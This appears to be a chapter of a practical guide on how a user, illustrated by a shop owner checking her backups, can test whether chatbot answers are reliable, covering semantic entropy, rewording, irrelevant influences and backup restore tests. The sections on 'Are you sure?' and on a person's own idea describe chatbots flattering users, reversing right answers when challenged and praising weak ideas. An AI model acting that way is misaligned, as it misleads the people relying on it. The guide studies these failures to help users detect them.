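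If 20 per cent of such answers are wrong and the false claim of a test has a likelihood ratio of 5, the chance of an error is 56 per cent. If the missing question were an independent sign with the same ratio, the odds of an error would rise to 25 to 4, a probability of 86 per cent. But both faults may occur because the chatbot can't see her system, in which case the second adds little evidence and 86 per cent is too high.

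If she found none of these faults, the answer could still be wrong. With a single sign like the one in the first example, 12 per cent of the answers without it are wrong. A false "your records are safe" could do so much harm that she might want the chance of an error to be below 1 per cent before acting on it. To get there from 20 per cent, her signs would have to catch at least 96 per cent of wrong answers, even if they never flagged a correct one, and no study has found signs that good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

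The warning signs are more useful for showing her what to check. Three of the faults in this answer concern the backups, so she can start with the phone test of the backup folder.

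## Warning signs that appear on asking again

The chatbot's answer about the customer records did not mention whether the software encrypts its backups. The owner can ask the chatbot that narrower question more than once. She can notice a contradiction between two replies as easily as one within a single answer.

### Ten answers to one question

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the words it rates as likely, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model has learned a fact well, the wording changes but the content stays the same. If it is guessing, the content changes too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls wrong answers that vary in this way *confabulations*. In the paper's example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes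 gives the right answer, a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies. The simplest version needs only the text of the answers:

1. Ask the question several times (Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten).
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that each answer in a group implies the others.
3. Work out the share *p* of the answers in each group.
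4. Add up −*p* ln *p* over all the groups.

Suppose the owner asks ten times whether her software encrypts its backups. Seven replies say that it does, two say that it does only if she has switched on a setting, and one says that it doesn't. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Simpler measures count "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as different answers, so a change of wording looks like doubt. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this, but the grouping can be wrong. In one test, the program separated answers that gave the exact launch date of a television service from one that gave only the year. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake,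 in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

The owner can compare the answers by eye and skip the logarithms. OATML considers about five answers plenty. She should start a new conversation each time and turn off the chatbot's memory, because a model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context.

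Long answers are harder to compare, since two of them may cover different points without disagreeing. To test biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim. The owner could likewise turn a page of security advice into three or four short questions.

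Yes-or-no questions need to be repeated more times than open ones. A model that picks yes or no at random will give the same answer three times in a row 25 per cent of the time, and five times in a row 6 per cent of the time. Guesses are more likely to differ on an open question, such as how the software protects its backups.

### How well disagreement predicts an error

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Semantic entropy scored 79 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a measure that ignored meaning. More recent work on older models gives similar figures. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports 67 to 83 per cent for a small Falcon model, depending on the questions. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), the best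 method, which also maps the logical relations between answers, scored roughly 69 to 86 per cent.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal doubt that its word-by-word probabilities don't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small Qwen model that chose D with almost complete certainty on a multiple-choice question whose right answer was B. In five samples, it gave D twice and A, B and C once each.

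The method has done less well on newer models. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy scored 74 per cent. Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage scored 75 per cent and took one answer instead of ten.

Pandey and colleagues did better, at 79 per cent, by combining that percentage with a count of doubtful phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "maybe" and "not sure", set against phrases that suggest checking. Answers whose reasoning contained no doubtful phrases were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent of all answers. On these figures, doubtful phrases preceded about 95 per cent of wrong answers but also about 70 per cent of right ones, so their absence is much more informative than their presence. A user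 who can see a chatbot's reasoning could look for these phrases, but only a quarter of the answers had none, including just 7 of the 775 from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest results. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 48 and 62 per cent on seven sets of questions, so it was often no better than guessing. The models' wrong answers tended to fall into a single group, which happened for 39 per cent of the wrongly answered questions in a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions and 99 per cent in a set about financial texts with easily confused names.

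Part of the problem was probably that Pawar and colleagues' program grouped together answers whose texts were similar enough. A measure that used the same similarity scores without grouping the answers scored 75 per cent on the financial texts and 77 per cent on amounts in handwritten cheques, so the answers must have differed somewhat, perhaps in a single name or digit. The owner should compare the names, numbers and settings in the replies, because the gist may be the same every time.

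### Errors that come back every time

A model that has learned something false will repeat it when asked again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 further answers to the same question all mean the same thing. In their tests on four fairly small models, semantic entropy scored 82 to 92 per cent on errors that varied, but only 36 to 54 per cent on self-consistent ones. A score can fall below 50 per cent because a self-consistent error has no entropy, while right answers sometimes vary enough in wording or content to have some.

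Larger Qwen and Llama models gave far fewer wrong answers that changed when the question was asked again, but about as many that stayed the same as smaller models did, or slightly more. If this holds for other models, asking again will reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve.

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Chance of error after matching answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Half | 11% |
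| Nine in ten | 18% |
| All | 20% |

In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes, and said that AI failures are most dangerous when they are confident and systematic. The uncorrected food regulation shows how such mistakes can arise. A user who asked any of those five models about it ten times might well have got the same wrong answer each time. A model from another company may give a different answer, unless it shares the error.

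*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal states to avoid the extra computation of generating repeated answers. Users of ordinary chatbots can't see those states.

### The same symptoms in other words

Repeating a question word for word shows only how much the answer varies by chance. Rewording it also shows how much the answer depends on the user's phrasing.

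*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when laypeople describe a problem themselves. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups and gave them the scenarios. Three groups each consulted one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

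When given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. People without an assigned model chose the right action about as often as those who consulted one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

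Some of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more later in only 7 of those 16. More was lost afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Only 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were right, and participants who chose among them did only slightly better, with 38.7 per cent of their listed conditions right.

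Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times report. One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other also mentioned a stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care.

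Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent replies to very similar messages, but only the second participant reported a sudden headache that was the worst of their life, which is a recognised warning sign of a bleed. GPT-4o should have asked the first participant how the headache began, and not asking was arguably a worse fault than the inconsistency.

When a user rewords a question and gets a different answer, the system's reply may be arbitrary, or the new wording may have added a fact that matters. She can ask the system which difference between the two descriptions changed its advice. If it names a fact, she can check whether that fact is true in her case. Until she knows, the more cautious answer is usually safer to follow, particularly in a possible emergency.

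The headache example is one pair of messages, so it doesn't show how often rewording changes medical advice. The trial ran between August and October 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had since retired the model, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

One participant seems to have tested the model another way, by withholding a fact and later using it to judge the model's suggestions. The shop owner could do the same with a broken router by not mentioning that a light is flickering. If the chatbot blames the power supply, she can ask what else she would notice if that were true, and see whether it mentions a flickering light. A match is only modest evidence, since several faults might make a light flicker.

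### Pictures that change investment advice

Irrelevant information can also change the answer. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested this on eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, using an investment game with a correct answer.

In each of six rounds, a model chose between a bond that always paid 3 dollars and a stock that either gained or lost 10 dollars. A good stock gained 75 per cent of the time and a bad one 25 per cent. The model wasn't told which kind it had, but it saw the stock's result after every round. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 80 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, one gain raises *p* to 75 per cent and two gains in a row raise it to 90 per cent. To get the highest average payoff, the model should therefore buy the stock after two straight gains,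 but not after one.

Before each choice, each model saw one of 691 pictures, such as a successful marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories that the picture brought to mind. The instructions said that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, the models chose the stock less than 40 per cent of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52 per cent of the time after the most positive ones. After adjusting for earlier choices and results, Zheng estimates the effect at 16.8 percentage points.

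The pictures affected the GPT-5 models less than the older ones. The pictures hardly changed the models' stated probability that the stock was good, which stayed close to the correct figure. But they did have a small effect on that probability when Zheng asked for it immediately after the picture.

A user can check for this kind of gap by asking for the probability and the possible payoffs, then calculating the average payoff herself. If the system gives a 70 per cent chance that the stock is good, the stock is worth 10 × 0.7 − 5 = 2 dollars on average, so a recommendation to buy it instead of the bond contradicts the system's estimate. In Zheng's experiment, telling the models to base their choice only on their stated probability did not close the gap.

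She can also ask again in a new conversation that contains only the question, since what she said earlier might have affected the advice. An owner who has been telling the chatbot about a burglary next door might get different advice about her records than one who has been praising her software.

Some influences on a model's advice are the same in every conversation. Zheng further trained two copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews, one on positive reviews and the other on negative ones. The copy trained on positive reviews then chose the stock 51 per cent of the time, and the other chose it 42 per cent of the time. Someone who used only one copy could reword the question many times without discovering that the reviews had affected its advice.

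### "Are you sure?"

Many people test an answer by asking the system whether it is sure. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues did this to ten language models on seven kinds of task. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and every model was less accurate afterwards.

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may reverse its answer out of sycophancy, because the question suggests that the user has doubts. A reversal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first answer was wrong.

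Suppose 20 per cent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it reverses 60 per cent of wrong answers and 50 per cent of right ones when the user challenges it. A wrong answer is then only 1.2 times as likely to be reversed as a right one. A reversal raises the chance that the first answer was wrong from 20 to 23 per cent, and if the chatbot keeps its answer, the chance falls to 17 per cent. The models in the 2023 experiment are long out of date, and a current one may be less likely to abandon a right answer when challenged.

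The reasons in the second reply may be more useful than the reversal. The owner knows where to look if the reply is "The encryption covers the main database, but a separate program makes the backups", but she has nothing to check if it is only "You're right, I apologise". As in the medical experiments described earlier, an objection helps only if it contains new information.

The owner can test for flattery by asking about her backups in two new conversations. In one she writes that she thinks they are encrypted, in the other that she thinks they are not, and each time she asks whether she is right.

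| Reply when she suggests "encrypted" | Reply when she suggests "not encrypted" | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Encrypted | Her opinion didn't decide the answer, which may still be a consistent error |
| Not encrypted | Not encrypted | The same |
| Encrypted | Not encrypted | The chatbot is probably following her opinion |
| Not encrypted | Encrypted | The chatbot may be guessing, or contradicting her |

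If the chatbot agrees with her both times, one of its replies is right, but she can't tell which. She has learned only that she can't rely on its agreement on this question.

### One's own idea as a stranger's

Flattery is harder to escape after weeks of conversation. Some people come to believe that they have made a scientific breakthrough with an AI system's help, because the system keeps telling them so. A fresh conversation offers them a quick check:

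1. Choose a leading model that hasn't discussed the idea, and use a new account or turn off all memory and personal settings.
2. Decide in advance how much weight its verdict will have.
3. Attach a summary of the idea and the evidence, and ask for an assessment without saying whose work it is.
4. Don't take a critical verdict back to the first system for a reply, because it may explain the criticism away.

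The second step matters because someone who hopes for praise can easily dismiss a bad review. Even the new model may start to flatter the user once a longer conversation reveals what he wants to hear.

The check doesn't always work. One writer tried it on an essay about ageing that he half-jokingly considered the work of a crank. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 for novelty, because biologists had studied the idea for decades. The essay wasn't nonsense, though, and the low novelty score was what a would-be discoverer needed to know.

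A hostile question can bias the verdict too. Another person had AI systems produce a long text and did not read the final version. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays. When the request was to filter out spam from cranks, however, the verdict was that a crank had written it. The requests may have influenced both verdicts. A user does better to ask a neutral question and look for specific objections that he can investigate.

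A favourable verdict doesn't make the idea true. If the idea concerns something measurable, its author can write down a prediction that rival theories don't make, decide how to analyse the result, and only then run the experiment. Even someone who can't judge the theory may be able to see the result.

### Whether people act on contradictions

Asking again helps only if users respond sensibly to what they find. People seem to rely less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found this in a 2025 study of 308 people who used an AI system's answers to factual questions. However, the participants could see the contradictions without asking a follow-up question.

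An experiment published in 2024 by Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues more closely resembles asking again. In it, 252 people read one to three AI-written passages about the same question. Inconsistencies between the passages lowered participants' opinion of the AI system but improved their understanding of the information. The benefit was clearest for people who read two passages, so a user without time for ten answers may still gain from a second. Neither experiment shows how often people ask again on their own.

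### Restoring one file

The chatbot can't tell the owner what is in a backup folder it can't access, however many times she asks. But she can divide her question about security into smaller ones, some of which she can check herself. The chatbot can suggest tests, as long as it first explains what she would see if its answer were wrong. She should prefer tests whose results she can understand without its help.

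Suppose the chatbot says that her backups are working and her records are therefore secure. She can test the first half of this claim by restoring one file:

1. She picks a customer file that she changed last week and notes one detail, such as a new telephone number.
2. She restores the backup copy to a separate folder, so that it can't overwrite the original.
3. She opens the restored copy and looks for the telephone number.

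If the number is there, the backup has run since she made the change, and she knows how to recover that file. Other files may still be damaged, so she should try more than a few.

The second half of the claim doesn't follow from the first. A working backup protects the shop against losing its records in a fire, but not against a thief who copies them. The risk of theft needs different tests, and each covers only part of it.

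| Test | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one file | The shop can recover that file | Who else can read the backup |
| Open the backup folder's address on a phone that isn't logged in | That address doesn't show the records to everyone | Whether another address does |
| Try a former employee's password, with that person's consent | That password no longer works | Whether other old passwords do |
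| Open a copy of the backup in a plain text editor | No customer names are readable | Whether the file is encrypted or only compressed |

If the text editor shows customer names, at least part of the backup is not encrypted, whatever the chatbot says.

The owner can also learn something about security by repeating the test on a computer that has never held the shop's passwords. If she needs a password to open the backup there, this copy has some protection, though the test doesn't show how strong it is. If the customer file opens without one, the backup works, but a thief who copied it could read the records as easily as she can.
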